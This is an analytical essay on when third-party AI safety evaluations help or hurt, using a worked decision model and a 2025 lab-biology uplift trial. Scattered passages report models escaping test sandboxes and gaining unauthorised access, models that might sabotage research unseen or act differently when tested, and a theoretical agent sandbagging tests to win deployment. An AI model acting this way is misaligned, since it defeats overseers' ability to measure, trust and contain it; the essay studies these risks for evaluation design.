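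The argument from Case B should stop an evaluator from testing only if the evaluator is quite sure that the developer would hold back an untested model. When the developer releases an untested model at a prior of 0.3, the evaluator loses 53 on average. If the developer would do so with probability h, and would still heed a flag, the test is worth 53h − 5.7 to the evaluator, which is positive once h exceeds about 11%.

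### How much of the harm does the developer bear?

Economists have good theoretical reasons to expect a developer to count less than the full harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes three elements in its model of AI racing, namely the danger a firm imposes on others, the discounting of the future, and the contest for the prize. It describes underinvestment in safety by competing firms as a familiar mechanism. These are models, and nobody has measured a developer's real threshold.

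The objection is that a disaster would hurt the developer too. It could face ruinous lawsuits and lose its customers, and the worst disasters would harm everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* mentions a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a common disaster. In that model, the risk rules out perpetual racing when it is high but not when it is low.

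In Case B, the test's value to the evaluator depends on how much less the developer would lose from a dangerous release than the evaluator, who would lose 200. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer holds back an untested model only if it would lose more than about 23, and deploys a cleared one only if it would lose less than 105. The test therefore harms the evaluator only when the developer would hold back a model with a 30% risk but deploy one with an 8.7% risk. If the developer would lose only 15, it would deploy the untested model, and the same test would be worth 47.3 to the evaluator.

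A developer that counts the harm in full can also cause the loss if it is more optimistic than the evaluator. Suppose both use a threshold of 4.8%, but the developer's prior is 10% and the evaluator's is 30%. Without the test, the developer holds the model back. After a clear result, its estimate falls to 2.4% and it deploys, while the evaluator's estimate is still 8.7%. By the evaluator's estimate, the test again causes a loss of 5.7.

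### Does a clear result lead to deployment?

If the developer acts on the result only with probability r, the loss in Case B shrinks to 5.7r, so a test that the developer usually ignores does little harm. But the developer may ignore some results more than others. The test is valuable in Case A because a flag stops a release, and harmful in Case B because a clear result permits one. A developer that acted on every clear result and ignored every flag would make the test worthless in Case A and leave the full loss in Case B. Commercial pressure encourages this kind of selectivity. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure within companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

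In the best-documented cases, however, developers responded to unfavourable outside tests by fixing the problem before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version of the model, with the separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and the public release followed on 17 November. Brundage and colleagues also cite tests by the British and American government institutes that found problems which developers then fixed before release. These cases do not show whether favourable findings brought any release forward.

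Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 indirectly supports the premise. In the company's 2024 experiment on basic biology, participants with access to Claude did no better than those with only the internet. In a later experiment, participants had up to two days to plan how to obtain biological weapons, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic then added stronger protections because it could no longer safely rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. If the results had ruled out that danger, Anthropic might well have left those protections out.

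### What publication adds

Evaluators often publish their results, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, so that regulators, customers and journalists can see them, not just the developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists support for procurement decisions and greater public trust among the benefits of third-party evaluation.

This is a serious objection to the figure of −5.7, which counts only the developer's response. If a regulator with the evaluator's threshold reads the published result and has a 40% chance of stopping a release at 8.7%, the loss falls to about 3.4. Within Case B, however, publication can at best reduce the loss to zero, because the model would have stayed off the market without the test. Any net gain has to come from other decisions, such as the rules a regulator writes for later models. Greater public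 trust can also increase the loss if a clear result leads more people to use a model that the evaluator would have kept off the market.

An evaluator that wants to serve several audiences should plan for all of them. In a simulation by Iqbal and Rainforth, two decision-makers followed different rules and had different sets of options. A design that gave weight to both did better on average than one tailored to either, especially when the two had few options in common.

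### Relaxed precautions

A reassuring result might also lead a developer to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of this by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which each firm trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a firm build either an equally capable system at lower risk or a more capable system at the same risk, and competition pushes it towards the second.

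In this model, competition can cancel the entire benefit of the breakthrough. The breakthrough can increase risk overall only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements always reduce risk when firms already operate at the limit of performance, so they may help most where firms care least about safety.

Something similar happens in Case A of the running example if we add a precaution, monitoring after release, that halves the harm from a dangerous model. If the developer always keeps the monitoring on, the test is worth 7.1 to the evaluator. If the developer switches it off after every clear result, the test is worth 5.1, so the evaluator loses part of the benefit but is still better off with the test.

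It is plausible that outside tests cause developers to relax their precautions, but this remains a guess. Trager and colleagues' model concerns safety techniques, not test results, and it contains no field data. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which in its tests cut the number of queries passed to another model by about 85%, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports. Anthropic said the safeguards had blocked too many harmless questions. Its own assessments still found that the model could give a malicious user significant help, so the change was not a response to a reassuring test result.

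### Narrow tests presented as approval

Most tests cover only some of the ways a model could be dangerous. Suppose that in Case B half of the dangerous models are dangerous in biology and half in some other way, and that the test looks only at biology. It catches 80% of the first group but flags only 10% of the second, the same rate as for safe models. It therefore catches 45% of all dangerous models, and a clear result lowers the overall probability of danger only to about 21%. A developer that understood this would hold the model back, but one that took the result as a general clearance would believe the probability was 8.7% and deploy. The evaluator would lose 26.7 per model, and the developer would lose 0.3.

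The mistake thus hurts the developer too. Evidence cannot hurt the developer in expectation if the developer reads it correctly. Unlike in the original Case B, the evaluator can remedy this by explaining what the test leaves out, but only if the misreading is unintentional and readers see the explanation.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow setting but that people take as evidence of broader safety. It warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a Google DeepMind model could not secretly work against its overseers. It warns that test scores give no assurance that the company will keep up its oversight when money is at stake, and that results for one version of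 a model do not carry over to later versions unless the company controls and records what it changes. The change in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals illustrates this second problem.

There is better evidence for this route than for relaxed precautions. Tests are narrow, and people do describe them broadly. Outlook Business, for example, reported the outcome of a review prompted by national security concerns as a "green light" for GPT-5.6. But the evidence doesn't include a documented case in which a developer released a dangerous model because somebody read a narrow result too broadly.

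### Dangerous knowledge and accidents during testing

A study can also do harm without changing the deployment decision. A report that explains how a safeguard failed may teach attackers how to get past it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) accept this as a good reason to leave some safety research unpublished, such as work on defences against attack. They consider research into how models work internally relatively harmless to publish. Their argument is general, and they do not identify an attack that drew on a published evaluation.

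Accidents during testing are better documented. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. A third-party evaluator that tests what an AI agent can do on its own takes a similar risk, and should count that risk against the study's value whatever the developer does with the results.

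### Safety work that makes deployment possible

Case B is an instance of a wider argument about AI safety, that work to make a model safer can lead a company to release something it would have been better to keep back. A repair can have this effect as easily as a test can. Suppose engineers halve the probability of danger in Case B from 30% to 15%. This is below the developer's threshold, so the developer deploys, and the evaluator's payoff falls from 0 to −21.5. A repair that reduced the probability to 2% would have been good for both parties.

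Safety work does make deployment possible. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 after a US export control order, and that the government lifted the restrictions once the company had added safeguards. Delaney and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to users. Neither example shows that the deployments did more harm than good, and that part of the argument remains unproven.

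The essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* contends that no technical advance in safety is good in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. Companies use better control over their models almost at once to ship products faster. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. One reader of the essay replied that obedient AI could still be helpful on balance if AI that nobody can control is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. Another thought tests for dangerous capabilities deserve an exception because they make the risks harder to deny. That defence applies much better when a test finds a dangerous capability than when it finds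 none.

Flagging risks may do harm when several companies compete. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues that, without regulation, only cautious companies act on warnings, so they slow down and reckless companies take the lead. The essay concedes that its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. The argument also depends on companies differing a good deal in how they respond to findings. Six leading companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes third-party evaluations, which could narrow those differences, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that the commitments are voluntary. An evaluator worried about this effect has a reason to test the least cautious companies too, if they allow it.

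## How test quality changes the evaluator's incentive

The same test, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, raises the evaluator's payoff by 15.1 in Case A and lowers it by 5.7 in Case B. As long as the developer acts on the result, both figures change gradually with the test's accuracy. If the test is too weak to influence the developer, a small improvement makes no difference. Once the test is just accurate enough for a result to move the developer across its 20% threshold, the evaluator's payoff jumps in Case A and drops sharply in Case B.

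### Sensitivity

With f fixed at 0.1, the test's value to the evaluator depends on s. In Case A, one model in ten is dangerous, and each dangerous model the developer holds back saves the evaluator 200. If the developer acts on the test's flags, the test is worth 20s − 0.9, where 0.9 is the benefit lost to false alarms. In Case B, a test that persuades the developer to release the cleared models is worth 6.3 − 60(1 − s), where 6.3 is the benefit from safe releases and 60(1 − s) is the harm from dangerous models the test misses.

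| Sensitivity | Case A: value to evaluator | Case A: value to developer | Case B: value to evaluator | Case B: value to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.225 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.475 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −25.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 11.1 | 1.5 | −17.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 15.1 | 2.3 | −5.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.895 | 17.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
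| 1 | 19.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

At 0.225 in Case A and 0.475 in Case B the developer is exactly indifferent, and the table assumes that it follows the result.

In Case A, a test with s below 0.225 is worthless because the probability of danger stays under 20% even after a flag. With s = 0.2, a flag raises the probability from 10% to 18%, and the developer still deploys. Once s reaches 0.225, the developer holds back flagged models, and the test's value jumps from zero to 3.6. Until s reaches about 0.6, the probability of danger after a clear result remains above the evaluator's own threshold of 4.8%, so the evaluator would prefer the developer to hold back the cleared models too. The test is still worth having, because the developer would have released those models without it.

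In Case B, the developer releases no models until s reaches 0.475, because below that level the probability of danger is still above 20% after a clear result. At 0.475 the developer starts to release cleared models, and a fifth of them are dangerous. The evaluator gains 6.3 from the safe ones and loses 31.5 from the dangerous ones, so a test only just good enough to convince the developer is the worst one the evaluator could run. Each further percentage point of sensitivity raises the evaluator's payoff by 0.6. At 0.895, a clear result lowers the probability of danger to 4.8%, the evaluator breaks even on the releases, and any better test gives it a net gain.

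The developer's payoff never jumps, because the developer is indifferent between deploying and holding back at each boundary. The evaluator is far from indifferent, because it loses five times as much as the developer from a dangerous release. In Case B, a developer has almost no reason to care whether a test has a sensitivity of 0.45 or 0.5, but the evaluator's payoff is 0 with one and −23.7 with the other.

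### False alarms

In Case A with s fixed at 0.8, as long as the developer heeds flags, the test is worth 16 − 9f to the evaluator, where f is the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Probability of danger after a flag | Value to evaluator | Value to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 13.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 18% | 0 | 0 |

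False alarms reduce the test's value to the evaluator only slightly at first, since each one forgoes a gain of only 10. Their larger effect is to make flags less credible. Once f passes about 0.36, a flag no longer raises the probability of danger to 20%, so the developer ignores it and the test's value falls from 12.8 to zero. The same 20% threshold sets the lower limit on sensitivity, since the developer in Case A heeds a flag only if s is at least 2.25 times f.

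An evaluator can often flag models more readily, for example by lowering the score that counts as dangerous. This catches more dangerous models but produces more false alarms. In Case A, the evaluator should accept up to about 2.2 extra percentage points of false alarms for each extra point of sensitivity, while the developer would accept less than half a point. A test with s = 0.95 and f = 0.3 is worth 16.3 to the evaluator, more than the original test, but one with s = 0.99 and f = 0.5 is worth nothing to it because the developer ignores the result.

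In Case B, reducing false alarms alone would not make the test benefit the evaluator. If f fell to zero with s still at 0.8, the evaluator would lose 5 instead of 5.7, because the harm comes from missed dangers. Even with no false alarms, the test would need a sensitivity above 0.88 to benefit the evaluator.

### Paying for a better test

Better tests usually cost more. Suppose that three tests, all with f = 0.1, cost 2, 4 and 8 per model.

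| Sensitivity | Cost | Case A: value | Case A: net of cost | Case B: value | Case B: net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 11.1 | 9.1 | −17.7 | −19.7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 15.1 | 11.1 | −5.7 | −9.7 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 3.3 | −4.7 |

The middle test is the best choice in Case A. Upgrading from the cheapest test to the middle one costs 2 and adds 4, while upgrading again to the most accurate costs another 4 and adds only 3. In Case B, no test is worth its cost. But if somebody is going to run the cheap test anyway, the evaluator should pay to upgrade it, because going from s = 0.6 to s = 0.95 costs 6 and improves the evaluator's position by 21.

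An evaluator may not know which case it faces. With these numbers, it should run no test if it thinks Case A is less than 32% likely, the most accurate test if it thinks Case A is 32% to 83% likely, and a less accurate test above that. The extra accuracy is poor value in Case A, where the developer would have deployed untested, but it limits the damage if the developer would have held back.

Running a second test is another way to raise sensitivity. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) analyses release gates that require a model to pass a set number of tests. Suppose the evaluator runs two copies of the s = 0.8 test whose errors are independent, and the developer releases only models that pass both. Together the tests have s = 0.96 and f = 0.19. Before costs, this turns the evaluator's loss of 5.7 in Case B into a gain of about 3.3. If the second test shares some of the first one's blind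 spots and catches only half of what the first missed, the evaluator still loses about 0.3. A second test is therefore worth much more if it detects danger in a different way.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The flat stretches at low sensitivity are an instance of a general result. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, even to a person deciding alone. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the theorem for finitely many states of the world and finitely many results. Let θ measure the quality of the information, with θ = 0 for a source that reveals nothing, and let V(θ) be the decider's best expected payoff. The slope of V at zero is zero if, near θ = 0, the probability of each result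 varies smoothly with θ and the best action after each result changes continuously, starting from the same action for every result at θ = 0.

This is because a decider with very weak evidence takes almost the same action after every result. A slight increase in θ makes some results more likely in a given state and others less likely, but the probabilities still sum to one. If the action is the same after every result, these changes cancel out and the payoff doesn't change.

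Small amounts of information are therefore not worth buying when even the first unit costs something. Chade and Schlee list further consequences: demand for information jumps as its price changes, nobody buys a little of it, and people tend to specialise in producing it. *Contracting for Information* (2026) gives an example where the buyer spends either nothing or more than a fixed minimum.

When the developer chooses between a few distinct actions, such as deploying and holding back, the result follows from the rule that a test is worth nothing if it changes no action. Whitmeyer (2024) notes in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that information usually cannot change the choice if it barely moves the prior.

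In later work, Chade and Schlee point out that the theorem can fail if the decider is initially indifferent between two actions, because then the slightest evidence can change the decision. It can also fail if a small increase in θ produces results that change beliefs a lot. In Case A, this happens when the test never raises a false alarm. Every flag is then conclusive, so the developer heeds it and the test is worth 20s however small s is. A cheap search for conclusive proof of danger can thus be worthwhile even if it usually finds nothing, whereas a cheap test that yields only hints may not be. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) give a condition for the theorem that depends only on the information, not on the decider's preferences. When the condition fails, the first bit of information has positive value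 for some decider.

How one measures the amount of information also matters. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, measure it by sample size in a world with two possible states. The value of an extra observation starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. As the price rises, demand drops suddenly to zero, and the smallest purchase worth making costs, on average, more than 2.5% of what is at stake. Whitmeyer instead measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and lets the decision-maker pick the most useful source for each amount of information. The first unit then always has positive value. If an adversary picks the least useful source for each amount, the first unit is almost always worthless.

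Whitmeyer's result suggests how an evaluator with little money should spend it. Suppose an evaluator in Case A can spend only 1 per model. It could run a weak test (s = 0.2, f = 0.1) on every model, but it would gain nothing because the developer would ignore the flags. It could instead run the test that costs 4 on a random quarter of the models, which would be worth about 3.8 per model on average. In Case B, concentrating the money this way gains the evaluator nothing, because the stronger test does harm wherever it runs.

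A weak test may also be useful when combined with other evidence. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* argues that people who expect free information later may acquire more information now than they otherwise would. In Case A, two independent tests with s = 0.2 and f = 0.1 are each worthless alone, but if both flag the same model, the probability that it is dangerous rises to about 31%. The developer then holds the model back, and the pair is worth about 0.7 to the evaluator. An evaluator should therefore find out what else the developer will know before dismissing a weak test.

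The theory of a single decider leaves out the evaluator's main risk. As test quality improves, a test's value to a single decider stays flat and then rises, so the worst outcome is a wasted fee. When the developer decides, the test's value to the evaluator can stay flat and then fall, as it does in Case B at s = 0.475.

### If the test revealed the truth

A perfect test (s = 1, f = 0) is worth 20 to the evaluator and 4 to the developer in Case A, and 7 to each in Case B. Neither party can lose from such a test as long as both want to release safe models and hold back dangerous ones, because the developer then takes the action both prefer in every state. No other arrangement could give either party more. Their thresholds and priors may differ widely, but these affect the decision only when there is doubt about whether the model is safe.

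The argument fails if the developer would deploy a model it knows to be dangerous. Suppose first that every dangerous model is profitable for the developer, because others bear nearly all the harm. The developer then deploys regardless of the test result, and even a perfect test is worth nothing to the evaluator. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this among the ways evaluation can fail, because other priorities may override accurate results.

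A perfect test can also leave the evaluator worse off. Suppose that in Case B there are two equally common kinds of dangerous model. The evaluator loses 200 if either kind is released, but the developer loses 85 from releasing one kind and gains 5 from releasing the other. The developer's average loss from a dangerous model is still 40, so without a test it still holds the model back. A perfect test that reports only "dangerous" or "safe" is still worth 7 to the evaluator, because the developer cannot tell which dangerous models are profitable. If the test also identifies the kind of danger, the developer releases the profitable kind, and the evaluator is 23 worse off than with no test.

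*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Even when the available evidence reveals everything, full disclosure is not always best for the party that controls the disclosure. In the paper's example, that party always wants an investor to invest, but the investor gains from investing in only one of two equally likely states and loses in the other. Full disclosure leads to investment half the time. If the investor's gain in the good state is half its loss in the bad state, a deliberately vaguer message raises this to three quarters of the time.

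Tian also shows that better evidence never hurts a party that can freely discard information and commit in advance to how it will use the rest. This result doesn't cover an evaluator that has promised to report everything, or one whose raw results the developer can see.

### Narrow coverage and short access

Real evaluations are seldom close to perfect. They may leave out whole kinds of danger, try too few conditions, or examine parts of a system separately when the dangerous behaviour comes from their combination, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. A model may also become riskier after the test, when somebody connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

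Even a test for one kind of danger can have too few prompts to reveal rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model gives harmful answers to a proportion q of such prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand, the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT test would draw no harmful answers 73% of the time. To reduce that chance below 5%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. For a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred, 299 are enough.

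To apply these figures to the running example, suppose that a dangerous model fails on one prompt in a thousand, that safe models never fail, and that any harmful answer counts as a flag. In Case A, the 313 prompts catch 27% of dangerous models and are worth about 5.4 to the evaluator. In Case B, they change nothing, because the developer is still too worried to deploy even after a clean result. At about 540 prompts, a clean result convinces the developer, and the evaluator loses 28. The evaluator breaks even only at about 2,150 prompts, slightly more than the largest set contains. An evaluator can at least report what a clean result rules out. For example, no failures in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, nearly six times the rate assumed here.

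How an evaluator should spread a small budget depends on the case. Li and colleagues find that the small pilot trials they study should recruit from a single subgroup, chosen by how large an effect the researcher expects there, how well that effect predicts the effect in later stages, and what recruitment costs. By analogy, an evaluator in Case A might look where danger seems most likely and cheapest to prove, since any convincing flag stops a release. In Case B, concentrating on one route to harm is risky because the evaluator's losses come from whatever it failed to examine.

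Evaluators may also lack the time and access to do better. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often had only days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, without seeing the model's internal workings. Those who must wait for the public version face usage limits that may keep their samples too small, and safeguards that hide what the model can do.

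Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both kinds of error. Evaluators who can inspect a model's internal activity can attack it more effectively and miss fewer dangers. Those with more time can repeat and debug their tests, so they are less likely to overstate a danger. Wider access has drawbacks for the developer, such as the staff time it takes and the risk that trade secrets leak, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards common in other industries could contain them.

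Careful evaluators say that they may have missed something. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no instances. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the researchers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms. Reviewing flagged runs in this way lowers f but does not reduce misses. Souly and colleagues warn that they tried only a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of escaping notice. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

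### Detection lag

The sensitivity of a testing programme can also fall over time as models become more capable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built an early model of this problem. They place danger on a single scale and assume that each level has its own detection rate, r(y), which reflects how well evaluators test for it. There are no false alarms. If the true level of danger is y and the level that should cause concern is y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

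exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

A model that has only just crossed the line is therefore very likely to go undetected, but later models are more likely to be caught as they move further past it.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers: a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and progress of one unit per period.

| Testing programme | Average lag if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
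|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | 0.5 periods | close to 0 |
| Weak throughout (a quarter of the strong rate) | 1.5 periods | just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then almost none | just under 0.5 periods | about 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 1.27 periods | about 40% |

The shorter lag in the last row is misleading, because it counts only the crossings that the tests detect. If the threshold lies above the level where testing declines, both the strong and the weak programme miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Testing only for the most severe dangers has the opposite weakness, because the evaluator learns little until models are well past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests just beyond current abilities with tests for much greater dangers.

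Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce the first two rows. At these rates, the strong programme catches 63% of models that are half a unit past the threshold, and the weak one catches 22%. If each also had a false alarm rate of 0.1, the developer in Case A would ignore the weak programme because its sensitivity is just below the required 0.225. In Case B the strong programme would do harm, because a sensitivity of 63% is high enough to reassure the developer but too low to protect the evaluator.

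The model dates from October 2024, and nobody has fitted it to a real testing programme. Its list of obstacles is still useful because several concern how people behave rather than measurement. Companies in a race may spend too little on tests for severe dangers. Faced with a deadline, they may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal.

### When results count, behaviour changes

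So far, s and f have been fixed properties of the test. Tian shows why they may depend on what the developer does with the results. In his model, an AI agent has a true ability η and chooses how well to perform on a test, a, which cannot exceed η. Underperforming costs the agent (η − a)²/2. The score becomes public with probability ω, and each extra point in a public score lowers the chance of deployment by ν. Deployment is worth B to the agent, and δ is the weight it puts on the future. Its best performance is then

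a* = η − δBων,

or zero if that expression is negative.

If nobody acts on the score, so that ω or ν is zero, the agent performs at its true ability. The more the score counts, the more the agent holds back. For example, with δ = 1, B = 20 and ν = 0.05, an agent with an ability of 10 scores 9 if its score is always public and 9.5 if it is public half the time. The test always measures performance perfectly, but performance becomes a worse guide to ability. Tian concludes that any valuation of more informative disclosure must account for how it changes the tested behaviour.

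The direction of the effect depends on how the score is used. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single deployment, and both perform better than they otherwise would because the better performer is more likely to win it. Tests for dangerous abilities create the opposite incentive, because a high score counts against release. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the agent gains from deployment and can adjust its performance accordingly.

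A sensitivity measured when nothing depended on the result may therefore be too high for an evaluator to rely on. Suppose s is 0.8 in a trial run but falls to 0.5 when a flag would stop a release. In Case A, the test is worth 9.1 to the evaluator instead of 15.1. In Case B, the developer still deploys after a clear result, and the evaluator's loss grows from 5.7 to 23.7.

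## A costly study examined: the 2025 trial of AI help with laboratory biology

Outsiders can seldom tell what an AI safety study cost, how often its method would miss a real danger, or how much its results changed anyone's mind. One trial allows rough answers to all three questions. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do practical work in biology. The trial cost $1.9 million and found no significant effect on its main measure.

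By then, AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR by a researcher who helped run the trial. But a high score on written questions doesn't show whether a beginner with a chatbot can get an experiment to work.

### Design and results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they worked without human guidance on basic tasks such as growing cells and assembling DNA. The materials were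 low risk. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous content switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. Staff from the three companies whose models were used, and from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, helped with it. All six companies could have acted on the result.

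The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%; P = 0.759). There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group.

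Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than evidence of a real effect. The AI group's confidence that AI was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

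### What a null result rules out

Active Site had planned for much higher completion rates than it saw. It assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With 75 people per group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the actual rates, it could detect only a very large effect.

A standard approximation gives the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect. With n people per group and completion rates p₁ and p₂, the trial has an 80% chance of a significant result when

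2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/n)

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance level and 0.842 to the 80% chance. With n = 76 and p₁ = 6.6%, p₂ is about 20%. The exact test that Hong and colleagues used is stricter and raises this to roughly 22%. The trial could therefore reliably detect a benefit only if AI at least tripled the completion rate. The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, but it had four.

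Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate with 80% reliability would have required about 245 people per group, more than three times the actual group size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. At that level, the trial could reliably detect a rise in the completion rate only if the rate reached about 26%.

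The null result is more informative about the absolute effect of AI than about its relative effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have doubled a novice's small chance of finishing. But the data make it unlikely that mid-2025 models raised the completion rate by more than about 7 percentage points under these conditions.

A significance test also fits the running example, with its significance level (here 0.05) as the false alarm rate and its power as the sensitivity, s. If a "dangerous" model is one that doubles the odds, s is 0.36. With the invented payoffs, the trial is then worth about 6.8 to the evaluator in Case A. It is worth nothing in Case B, because a null result leaves the probability of danger at 22% and the developer still holds the model back. If a dangerous model instead triples the odds, s is 0.73 and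 the value in Case A rises to about 14.2. But in Case B, a null result now lowers the probability of danger to 11%, so the developer deploys and the evaluator loses about 9.6 through false reassurance.

### How the results changed forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known, and told them the results three months later. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for completing all the core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

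| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. If the overall median forecast had been right, the trial would have had about a 77% chance of a significant result. Funding the study was therefore reasonable given what people believed at the time, even though it turned out to be too small.

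Survey respondents also estimated the probability that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Respondents cut their estimates of what novices can do in the laboratory by considerably more. That makes sense, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone tries to cause one, and on accidents unrelated to AI.

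Even a fall of a tenth of a percentage point matters when the stakes are this large. If we count only $1 trillion of damage, a $1.9 million study pays for itself if it lowers the probability of such an outbreak by about two in a million, which is less than a thousandth of the median forecaster's estimate of the risk. But a lower estimate doesn't make an outbreak less likely unless somebody acts on it, and the survey had no questions about actions.

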